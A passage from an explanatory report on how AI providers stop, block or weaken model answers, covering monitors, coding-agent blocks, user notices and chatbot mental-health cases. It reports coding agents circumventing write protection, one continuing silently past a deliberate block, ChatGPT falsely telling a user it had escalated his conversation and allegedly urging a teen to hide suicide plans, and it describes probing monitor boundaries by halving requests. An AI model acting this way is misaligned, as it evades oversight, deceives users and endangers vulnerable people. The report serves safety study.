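This step alone achieved little, because the models hardly ever used the token. The researchers then trained them on pairs of better and worse outputs. In some pairs, the better output reset after an unsafe fragment. In others, the better output was a safe answer, and the worse one abandoned a safe start for an unsafe answer.

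They tested the models on 1,033 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers:

| Model | Unsafe answers after ordinary training | Unsafe answers after backtracking training | How often the trained model reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.6% | 6.1% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.3% | 1.5% | 49.9% |

The Llama model reset about half of its answers, though only one in twenty would have been unsafe after ordinary training, so many of the resets were probably false alarms. The resets delayed the first useful text by about a second on these prompts, but making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of the delay with little loss of safety. In tests unrelated to safety, the models almost never reset.

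As with chatbots that delete text from the screen, the user may already have read the bad start, so the provider still needs hold-back.

Starting again is also wasteful when only one sentence in several pages needs replacing. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) proposes going back only as far as the faulty passage and replacing it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model instead outputs the type of violation and the number of tokens to delete. The 2026 paper reports that a model trained on the kind of data used in the 2025 paper did significantly worse than a standard model on a general chat benchmark, though the 2026 paper proposes a competing method.

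*Self-ReSET* (2026) applies the idea to models that reason before they answer. It suggests that learning from examples works poorly here because the examples show recoveries from mistakes in a fixed set of texts, and these mistakes look different from the ones the model makes in use. Reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and is rewarded for good results, lets it practise recovering from its own mistakes.

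In these methods, the model itself decides when to go back. A provider could try having a monitor insert the reset token instead. Since the model has learned to write a safe answer after that token, the user might get a useful reply rather than the half sentence a plain stop would leave.

### Reasoning cut short

*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when someone interrupts a model while it is reasoning. The researchers used mathematics problems, from school to competition level, and programming problems. The main tests covered three open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. The researchers recorded each model's full reasoning on a problem, then restarted it from a point between 10% and 90% of the way through, with an interruption added.

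In one version of the experiment, the researchers ended the model's reasoning early and required an answer. Answers were generally less accurate the earlier they did this. After an early cut on a hard problem, some answers were up to ten times as long as usual because the model kept reasoning in the answer. In programming tasks, it did so in code comments. A provider that cuts off reasoning to save time or computing may therefore save much less than it expects.

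In another version of the experiment, researchers told the model to hurry. This reduced accuracy only slightly on easy problems, but by up to 30% on hard ones. Some models stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, which the researchers call "panic".

Accuracy fell most when the researchers corrected the problem itself partway through, for example by changing the range of a variable. The drop reached 60% when the correction came late. In roughly 80% of the new errors, the model's output disputed the correction and the answer didn't incorporate it, even though the model's instructions had mentioned that corrections might arrive. Adding a short note that the user had confirmed the change, worded as if the model had written it, fixed this on the easier mathematics tests. It helped less with competition problems and programming.

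This last result suggests that a model may dismiss a genuine notice that a monitor puts into its reasoning. Some doubt is useful, since an attacker can plant a false notice in a web page that the model reads. The provider should therefore send real notices through a channel that text from users and web pages can't enter, and train the model to trust that channel.

No published study has measured how a chat model behaves after a monitor cuts off its answer. Wu and colleagues studied mathematics and programming rather than dialogue, and used mostly open-weight models because companies' interfaces don't allow this kind of intervention. Other research concerns interruptions by users. *IHBench* (2026) examines what a voice agent says after a customer interrupts, for instance to correct an address during an insurance claim. The agent should take in the correction and resume at the right step without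 repeating what the customer has already heard. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web-browsing agents with users who interrupt to add, revise or withdraw an instruction, by default 60% of the way through a task. These interruptions all give the agent new information about the task, while a monitor's stop may give it none.

Providers could fill this gap by taking conversations that a monitor has stopped from their own records and sending the model the same next message with three different histories: one cleared, one with the partial answer, and one with the partial answer and a notice. They could then count how often the model resumes the blocked text, refuses a harmless request or invents a reason for the interruption.

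### Agents whose actions are blocked

The evidence is better for coding agents, because an agent usually gets a message when something blocks its command and then carries on with the task.

In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier checks potentially risky actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent receives each denial as the result of its attempted action, along with an instruction to find a safer path and not try to get around the block. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

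If an agent can retry after a block, a false alarm leads to one retry instead of the loss of the whole task. Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 actions from its own staff's sessions. At that rate, an agent that takes 300 harmless actions has about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent, so a monitor that ended the session at the first block would cut most long tasks short.

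Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) claims that after a block, Claude "usually finds a safer way to proceed" or asks the user, but gives no rates for either. It reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, an Anthropic customer, include a denial. In one case it describes, an upload to an internal drive failed harmlessly, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public site, which would have leaked it. The classifier blocked this, and the software asked the user what to do.

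Independent tests suggest that the explanation an agent receives strongly affects whether it tries to get around a block. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued 100 real coding sessions with a simulated user and gave three models a task that required changing a write-protected file. When the models got only an error message, they tried to get past the protection in 87% to 94% of sessions. When the test also included a written project rule against editing protected files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 still tried in 13% of sessions.

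An agent may reasonably treat an unexplained error as a fault to repair, which probably explains much of the difference. It doesn't explain all of it, because in one session without the written rule, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified the protection as deliberate and carried on anyway, without mentioning it to the user.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested coding agents behind a gate whose refusal message identified it as a gate. In all 15 runs in which the gate blocked a path the agent needed, the agent stopped and reported the refusal. Across the wider test, agents tried to cross the gate in five of 90 steps, and the gate blocked every attempt. All five steps involved the same combination of agent and model. In one of those runs, the agent made seven attempts before reporting that it needed confirmation.

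Agents that meet only ordinary system errors tend to keep going. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran 12 coding agents with and without the kinds of restriction that companies place on their computers, such as limits on network access. The agents received no explanation. On the 82 tasks that remained possible under the strictest restrictions, the runs ended as follows:

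| Outcome | No restrictions | Strictest restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The agents rarely gave up sooner when restricted than when unrestricted. About a third of the restricted runs hit at least one block, and those that hit the network limit did so 10.5 times on average. Many agents found a permitted way to finish the task, but even the successful runs used 26% more tokens than without restrictions.

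Agents that keep trying after being blocked often fail. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) studied agents whose proposed actions went to a verifier for approval, and found that after a rejection they either recovered on the first attempt or got stuck in a loop. This supports a low limit on consecutive denials, such as Anthropic's limit of three. The denial message should also state that the block is deliberate and tell the agent how to ask for permission, because an agent that gets only an error code may spend the rest of its time trying to fix the error.

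### When interruptions distort learning

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked what repeated interruptions do to an agent that learns from rewards. Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Counting each trip as one choice, going outside earns an average of

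0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

which is less than 0.6. The robot learns to stay indoors, though its owners consider carrying more important and only wanted to keep it dry.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns to act as it should if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. To achieve this, they make the interruption temporarily override the robot's own choice of action instead of appearing as an event in its surroundings. The result then depends on how the robot learns. Two standard methods estimate the value of stepping outside differently (leaving out the usual discount for later rewards):

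Q-learning: reward now + value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward now + value of the next action actually taken

Stepping outside earns nothing, and the best next action is to carry a box, which is worth 1. Q-learning therefore values the step at 1, even if the override sends the robot back in. Sarsa counts the forced return, which is worth 0 here, so its estimate averages 0.5 and the robot learns to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is too after a simple change. The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, so interruptions must leave it some chance to explore. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended the idea to several agents learning together.

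The result applies only in a limited way to today's chatbots. A chatbot's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, so stopping one doesn't change the model. The problem can arise if the provider later trains the model on interrupted conversations. Even then, the proof for Q-learning doesn't carry over, because developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which directly make highly rewarded outputs more likely. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists these methods among those that are not safely interruptible without modification. The proof also assumes that the system tries every action in every situation, and a chatbot can't try every possible reply in every possible conversation.

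Wrongly stopping a model's answers during training could teach it to be vague. Suppose a provider scores a full answer to a difficult biology question at 1, a vague answer at 0.6 and a stopped answer at 0. If the monitor wrongly stops half of the full answers, they average 0.5, which is below the 0.6 for a vague answer, so training will push the model towards vague answers.

The provider wants the model to learn from interruptions of harmful answers, unlike those of the robot's trips outside. But if stopped answers score 0, the model can do better either by writing something harmless or by writing something harmful that the monitor misses. Leaving stopped conversations out of the training data doesn't solve this, and Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias. For example, if the monitor mostly stops long answers about biology, the model will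 see fewer of them in training. It would be safer to have experts judge a sample of the stopped answers and to score each one on its content rather than on whether the monitor fired.

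## Telling users about interruptions and keeping their trust

When a monitor intervenes, the provider has to decide how much to tell the user. Take the programmer whose question about a crashing file server set off a cybersecurity monitor. The provider has roughly four choices:

| What the provider does | What the programmer sees | What the programmer can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | A worse answer under the usual model's name | Use it, unaware of the problem |
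| Shows a general notice | "A safety check stopped this answer." | Guess at the cause and reword the question |
| Names the category | "A cybersecurity check stopped this answer." | Drop the attack program, or apply for verified access |
| Adds an appeal | The same notice, with a way to dispute it | Ask the provider to correct the mistake |

A provider can hide an intervention only if the user still gets an answer, so it has to switch models without telling the user or make the answer worse. If the text breaks off halfway through a sentence, the user will know something happened, though they may blame the network.

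### What an attacker learns from a notice

The case for secrecy is that attackers can use notices to find out where the monitor's boundary is. Suppose an attacker writes a request of 64 sentences, and one of them triggers the monitor. If the notice quotes that sentence, the attacker knows what to change. If it only reports that the monitor was triggered, the attacker can still find the sentence in six more attempts by sending half the request, seeing whether it triggers the monitor again, and continuing to halve the part that contains the sentence.

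Real monitors evaluate sentences together, so the search would usually take longer. But a vague notice only slows a patient attacker down, and naming a broad category such as cybersecurity adds little to what the attacker already knows about their request. Extra attempts do, however, give the provider more chances to notice the account.

Hiding the intervention altogether is more effective against attackers. They then have to detect it from the answer alone, and someone who needs a chatbot's help with a difficult procedure may not recognise a subtly weakened version of it. But an innocent user can't recognise it either. A student may spend weeks on a bad answer when a notice would have let them consult a textbook or another model. Most people who set off a monitor for a rare harm are innocent, so a provider that hides its interventions mostly misleads people it has no reason to stop.

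A sensible compromise is to tell the user that a monitor intervened and what subject prompted it, but to keep the exact passage, the score and the threshold secret.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic tried secrecy for one kind of request to Claude Fable 5. When it launched the model on June 9, it announced the model's handovers to Claude Opus 4.8, and users saw a notice when one happened.

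Anthropic treated requests about building frontier AI models differently, including requests about designing AI chips and setting up the systems that train large models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original passage from the system card, in which Anthropic wrote that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not hand the request to another model. Fable 5 would answer, but Anthropic would limit how useful the answer was.

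Anthropic listed modifying the prompt, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as possible methods. Steering vectors are lists of numbers that software adds to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour by training only a small number of weights.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, described the original safeguard as a silent switch to a less capable model, but the passage in the system card contradicts this. This matters because a weaker model still gives the best answer it can, whereas Anthropic had set out to make Fable 5's answers less effective.

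Anthropic forecast that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests in every million, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all organisations sent the same amount of traffic and all the affected requests came from one organisation in a thousand, about 30% of those organisations' requests would get weakened answers. AI developers probably send more requests than most customers, so the real share may have been much lower, but it could still have been far above 0.03%.

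Anthropic had two decisions to justify. It said it imposed the restriction because it worried that Fable 5 could help other developers build dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the company expected some developers to ignore the ban.

Anthropic later said it had kept the safeguard secret because one that people couldn't see or probe could be narrower and ready sooner. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the statement. This is a reasonable engineering argument, but Anthropic was already showing notices for biology, where a successful attacker could do far more harm, so it evidently didn't think a safeguard had to be secret to work.

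The passage was on page 13 of a 319-page document, and AI researchers found it within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes people who often disagree about AI policy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour.

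Critics also worried that academics could no longer test the model properly, according to Understanding AI. A researcher who compared Fable 5 with a rival on code for training models might have mistaken the safeguard's effect for a lack of ability. Lambert objected more broadly that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned". Once a provider has admitted to secretly weakening one kind of answer, users who get a poor answer on another subject may wonder whether the model made a mistake or the provider intervened.

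Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday, the day after the launch. It said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and that users should be able to see which safeguards were in place and why. Starting that week, flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. On June 11 the company revised the system card and recorded the change in its changelog. It also warned that the more visible safeguards might flag more harmless requests by mistake.

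The reversal didn't satisfy everyone, because some critics objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast.ai, complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Willison wanted the company to drop this category of refusals. Anthropic kept the refusals and said it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their AI chips.

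A notice makes that policy easier to check, though it can't show whether the policy is fair. The restriction also protects Anthropic from competitors, which gives the company a commercial reason to apply it too widely. Developers who can see each block can at least show others when that happens.

### Notices, labels and appeals

When the system that replaced the hidden safeguard hands a conversation to another model, Claude's apps display a notice explaining the switch, label the answer with the model that wrote it, and show the Opus model in the model picker, according to Anthropic. The label is useful because someone may copy an answer or return to it weeks later, when they have forgotten the notice.

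Users who would rather have the conversation pause can turn off "Switch models when a message is flagged", under "Capabilities" in the settings. Most people will probably learn about this setting only after their first handover, so the notice is a good place to link to it.

Users who think the monitor made a mistake can choose "Send feedback". Anthropic uses these reports to narrow its safeguards but doesn't promise to reconsider the request, so the feedback is a complaint rather than an appeal. People whose defensive security work repeatedly triggers the safeguards on Opus can apply for verification. This is closer to an appeal, but it only determines what they may do in future and doesn't review whether a particular stop was right.

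Having staff review appeals would take little time if few users appealed. If one in 20 did, staff would need about two hours per million exchanges, instead of the 42 it would take to review every stop. Making the reviews fast enough would be harder, because a programmer fixing a bug won't wait days for a decision. For a single answer, a second automated check that includes the user's explanation would be more useful. Attackers can lie, so the check shouldn't clear an answer on the explanation alone. Human review is more valuable when an account faces suspension, because the user has much more to lose and can wait a day.

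The wording of the notice also matters. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase refusals, found that 70% of refusals gave ethical reasons, 23% gave no reason, and only 6% cited a policy. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons 92% of the time, while GPT-4o gave no reason 92% of the time. The study links ethical reasons with blaming the user. A monitor's notice should give a reason, but not an ethical one. Since the user is probably innocent, it would be more accurate to say that an automated check stopped the answer and may have made a mistake.

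Some notices never reach the user. Many applications connect to models through a gateway, software that passes requests to one or more providers. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) describes a gateway that sent requests to a different provider after an error and still reported success. In another case, an answer failed partway through, but the software reported it as complete and the user's account was charged for it. These were technical failures, not safety stops, but an application that can't detect them may well lose a safety notice too. Developers should trigger a test refusal and check what appears on the user's screen.

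### Annoyance

Controlled studies can show how users react to refusals, but nearly all of them test refusals written by models or researchers, not stops by a monitor. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people in the United States rated a total of 3,840 responses. Each participant received a question and a harmless or malicious reason for asking it. For example, a participant asking about household chemicals might play a science teacher or someone planning to cause harm.

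The researchers wrote the responses in advance with GPT-4o, in five styles. The vague answers discussed the subject in general terms, left out anything practical and didn't admit to holding anything back. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, follow from the effects that the researchers report:

| Response | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency | Willingness to use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
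| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 | 5.49 |
| Deliberately vague answer | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 | 3.30 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 | 3.24 |
| Bare refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 | 2.51 |

Giving a reason for a refusal raised its transparency rating by about 1.5 points and its satisfaction rating by about 0.8. This is good evidence for explaining a stop, although users are still far less satisfied with an explained stop than with a full answer.

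Zheng and colleagues recommend the vague answer, which they call "partial compliance", but it closely resembles what Anthropic apologised for. Participants rated it slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, although it was the only style of refusal designed to hide that it was a refusal. They didn't have to act on the answers, so they never found out what problems the missing details would have caused them. A provider could instead give the safe part of an answer and say what it has left out. The researchers didn't test this, but it might keep much of the benefit without the deception.

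Explanations also help less when refusals are frequent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people in the United States each read 18 questions with prepared answers. One group saw no refusals, and the other four saw either two or four, with or without a reason. Participants who saw no reason rated their satisfaction with the refusals at about 1.2 out of 5. A reason raised this to 1.91 for people who saw two refusals, but only to 1.41 for those who saw four, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

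The reasons given for refusing were short and were about missing information rather than safety, so more specific explanations might have helped more. The refusal rates were also high, at 11% and 22% of answers. Most users of a narrow monitor see far fewer stops, and an explanation will probably help them. But a biologist whose questions keep setting off the monitor needs a more accurate monitor rather than a better explanation.

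User annoyance is a poor guide to where the threshold for interrupting should be. Participants preferred wrong answers to refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than correct ones. A provider that adjusted its monitor to maximise satisfaction might well end up with one that never interrupted a conversation.

### Distrust

People can be annoyed by a refusal and still trust the system. At the end of their study, Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rate the system on qualities including trustworthiness, competence and usefulness, and combined the ratings into one score. The score didn't differ detectably between the five groups. But participants with a strong need for definite answers rated systems that refused about 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale. Refusals also didn't make participants trust the remaining answers more, so a provider can't count on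 users to see an interruption as a sign of care.

The typical session lasted less than 17 minutes and nothing depended on the answers, so this is only weak evidence about people who rely on a chatbot at work. It also doesn't cover the distrust that Lambert described, which comes from learning that a provider has secretly made answers worse. Neither team tested whether participants trusted the next answer after being told that an earlier one had been deliberately weakened. Most of the evidence for this distrust is the public reaction to Fable 5, which came from people who were unusually well informed and had a stake in the matter.

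### Leaving

Users who say they wouldn't use a chatbot again may still return, so it is better to measure what people do. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied logs of real conversations with 15 models. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request once and answer it another time. In one case, two people sent Vicuna-13b an identical request for a violent gangster's speech. The model refused one, who left, and answered the other, who continued the conversation.

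Kireyev compared many such cases, adjusting for the content and riskiness of the request, and counted how often users sent another message. Thirteen combinations of model and user group had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect.

The adjustment greatly changed the estimates for some models. Koala-13b users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the estimated effect of the refusal itself was only about 3 points and may have been zero. People who send risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the answer, so a provider that compares stopped conversations with the rest will often overestimate how much stopping them drives users away.

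It isn't always a good sign when users keep chatting after a refusal, either. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, refusals seemed to increase the chance of another message, though the estimate was very uncertain. Of the messages these users sent after a refusal, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request.

Kireyev measured whether people left the conversation, but not whether they left the service. The logs come from research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers, who were presumably there to try out the models. Kireyev also cites a 2020 study of a bank's chatbot, in which about 45% of the people who stopped using it for good had experienced just one failure to make progress before leaving. But those failures weren't safety refusals, and people may have left for other reasons.

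App ratings are even weaker evidence. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) reports that the Android app for Gemini, Google's chatbot, fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars after an update in late August 2026. Users complained that its filters blocked harmless fiction and a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. Some reported losing whole conversations.

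The website took the ratings from an app-tracking company and didn't count how many reviewers mentioned the filters. Angry users may be more likely to leave reviews, and the update may also have changed other things that users disliked. Even if every new reviewer gave one star, their reviews would have to make up about 22% of the total to cause such a fall, so the lower figure probably reflects mainly recent reviews. The article, published on September 8, also dates the same complaint to September 9 in one place and August 9 in another.

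The complaints are still worth investigating, because they describe specific faults that Google could reproduce. They also show a drawback of telling users so little. Google's release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models", so users had to guess whether they had run into a new filter, a worse model or a bug.

A provider could measure how its notices affect customer loss without letting any dangerous text through. It would stop the same answers as before, but randomly show some users a general notice and others a notice that names the content category and offers an appeal. After a month, it could compare how many users in each group still used the service and how many had tried to get around the monitor.

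## Interrupting conversations with people in distress

A monitor that stops weapons instructions protects other people from the user. But a user who is suicidal or losing touch with reality is the one at risk, and interrupting them ends a conversation they turned to for help.

Morrin (2026) argues in JMIR Mental Health that mental health risk in chatbot use builds up over time. A message like "You're the only one who understands me" is little cause for concern on the first day, but more so after six weeks of nightly conversations. A monitor that scores each exchange separately would give it about the same score both times.

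Distress is far more common than attempts to build weapons. Stanford researchers cite an OpenAI estimate that more than a million ChatGPT users show suicidal intent each week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is more than one in 800.

### Allan Brooks

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a small-business owner in Ontario, Canada, that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, writes that the episode began on May 6 and lasted three weeks. The transcripts are more than a million words long. Adler (2025), who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed them with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. Adler found that ChatGPT had told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency about security flaws he had supposedly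 found.

Adler then ran some of the conversations through classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released in March 2025 for research on emotional well-being. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" with the user, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, and more than 90% for affirming that the user was unique, according to Futurism.

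Adler ran the classifiers afterwards, and OpenAI had not committed to using them in ChatGPT. The case is evidence that a warning signal was available, but not that OpenAI's staff ignored a live alarm.

The 85% figure also needs a comparison with ordinary conversations. ChatGPT may agree with almost everything in a chat about holiday plans too. If the classifiers flagged half of all ordinary messages, a provider couldn't stop conversations based on agreement alone. It would also need other signs, such as claims that grow grander each day or a user who has stopped sleeping.

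Once Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" and later that the conversation was marked for human review. Both statements were false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a review and has no access to any automatic flags. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team, which told him how to change the name ChatGPT called him. When he protested, he got a general message about AI errors.

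A false promise of help can be worse than no promise, because the user may stop looking for help elsewhere. Adler mentions another distressed user, who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives and who died in April 2025. If a monitor alerts someone, the application, not the model, should confirm this to the user.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that the company's moderation system scored every message and image while the conversations were under way, but that OpenAI never stopped one. The figures below are the family's allegations:

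| What the family alleges | Figure |
|---|---|
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged with more than 50% confidence | 181 |
| Flagged with more than 90% confidence | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week, December 2024 | 2 to 3 |
| Flagged messages per week, April 2025 | more than 20 |
| Self-harm score of the last photograph, which showed his preparations | 0% |

The family argues that OpenAI could have intervened because ChatGPT already refuses requests for copyrighted text. The model writes those refusals itself, so they don't establish that a monitor could end a conversation. But if the scores are accurate, OpenAI had the information it needed to act, whether or not it had built a way to do so.

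The family also alleges in the complaint that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a rule telling the model to refuse such conversations with an instruction to give users "a space" to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". They say OpenAI did this to keep people using the product, though a company might also write such a rule to avoid abandoning someone in a crisis. The more damaging allegation is that when Adam wrote that he wanted someone to discover his plans and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep them hidden.

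Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November. OpenAI called the death a tragedy but wrote that a full reading of the chat history shows it "was not caused by ChatGPT". It said the chatbot had directed the teen to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it.

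ChatGPT could have suggested help 100 times and still given dangerous answers. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

The family's lawyers also point to test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5. GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, correctly handled 100% of requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests and 73.5% in tests with several turns. The longer tests may also have used harder requests, which could explain part of the drop. Even so, a provider that tests only single prompts will learn little about how its model handles long conversations with people in distress.

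### Adding up warning signs

On the alleged figures, a monitor with a threshold of 90% would have fired 23 times, and one with a threshold of 50% would have fired 181 times. Neither would have reacted to the last photograph. A monitor that kept a running total could have treated the photograph as the latest event in a worsening crisis. A simple version updates the total once a day:

R = 0.9 × yesterday's R + messages flagged today

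Older warnings count for less over time. At three flagged messages a week, R settles at about 4, and at 20 a week it climbs towards 29. With a threshold of 15, the lower rate would never trigger the monitor. If the rate then jumped to 20 a week, it would trigger the monitor on the sixth day. The provider needs to store only one number per user, not the conversations.

The threshold of 15 is only an example, and a novelist writing about suicide could easily exceed it. A high total is therefore a better reason to check on the user than to cut off the conversation.

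A language model can also read the entire conversation for signs of trouble. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested this for unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. After each message, Claude Opus 4.1 judged the whole conversation so far several times. When all the judgments had to agree, it caught every unhealthy conversation without a false alarm, usually within the first few exchanges. But the test used only 30 invented dialogues, and attachment that shows within a few exchanges is much easier to catch than attachment that develops over weeks.

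Rereading everything also becomes expensive. If a million-word conversation consists of 2,000 exchanges of 500 words, a monitor that starts from the beginning after each exchange reads

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 2,000) ≈ 1 billion words

which is about a thousand times the length of the conversation. The provider could have the monitor keep a short summary instead, or reread the whole conversation only when the running total rises.

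### Switching to a different model

In late September 2025, OpenAI began switching sensitive and emotional conversations in ChatGPT to a different model. It switched models for individual messages and then returned to the user's chosen model, whereas Anthropic's handovers last for the rest of the conversation. With OpenAI's approach, a false alarm affects only one answer, but a person in a crisis may get replies in two styles, one warm and familiar and the other noticeably more formal.

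ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked, according to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*. People in distress are unlikely to ask, but many other users noticed the change and resented it. *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls* summarizes their demand as "Treat us like adults". Their complaint had some merit, because grief, dark fiction and an angry message about an ex-husband can all look like signs of a crisis.

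A notice is harder to word here than for a cybersecurity block. A programmer can dismiss "A cybersecurity check stopped this answer", but a notice that the system has flagged someone as mentally unwell could be hurtful and might be wrong. OpenAI could instead label each answer with the model that wrote it and explain in general terms why it sometimes switches models.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a model update had reduced answers that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. On difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, it scored the new version of GPT-5 at 91%, compared with 77% for the previous version. These figures are for a model with better training, so they don't measure how much the switching helped. OpenAI also set the standards and ran the tests. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that AI companies are more inclined to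 publish analyses that reflect well on them.

An outside test a year later was less favourable. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT before and after August 18, 2026, when OpenAI launched a set of protections called ChatGPT for Teens. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more than 4,000 prompts. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer a teenager to crisis help in more than one in four of the cases where it should have. The prompts and standards differ from OpenAI's, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

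### Alerting parents

OpenAI also introduced parental controls in September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, an automated system looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of reviewers decides whether to warn the parent. The warning does not include the transcript, and OpenAI expected it to arrive within hours.

If no parent responds, OpenAI can contact the police or emergency services, according to The Decoder. Only a month earlier, the company had said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*.

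The reviewers cause much of the delay, but they screen out false alarms. Suppose 150 of 100,000 linked teenagers show real signs of danger in a week, and a monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 135 teenagers correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so without reviewers, nearly nine in ten alarming messages to parents would be mistakes. At five minutes per case, reviewers need about 95 hours to check everyone flagged that week.

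A mistaken alert can do lasting damage. Some teenagers talk to a chatbot because a parent is violent, or because they are gay and the parent would throw them out if they found out. Others may never mention a dark thought again after an alert. So the reviewers need to consider who will read the alert as well as whether the danger is real.

OpenAI widened the alerts in 2026. In July, it began telling parents when it bans a linked teenager's account over violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). These alerts exclude fiction, gaming, political discussion and general anger, according to the update on OpenAI's parental controls page, *Einführung von Kindersicherungen*. In August, OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders.

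None of this helps a teenager whose account isn't linked, as Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* points out. Since January 2026 OpenAI has tried to estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, so it can apply its other protections for teenagers automatically. The Youth AI Safety Institute registered test accounts as adults, and over many days none of them switched to the teenage version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

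### Two tests of the alerts

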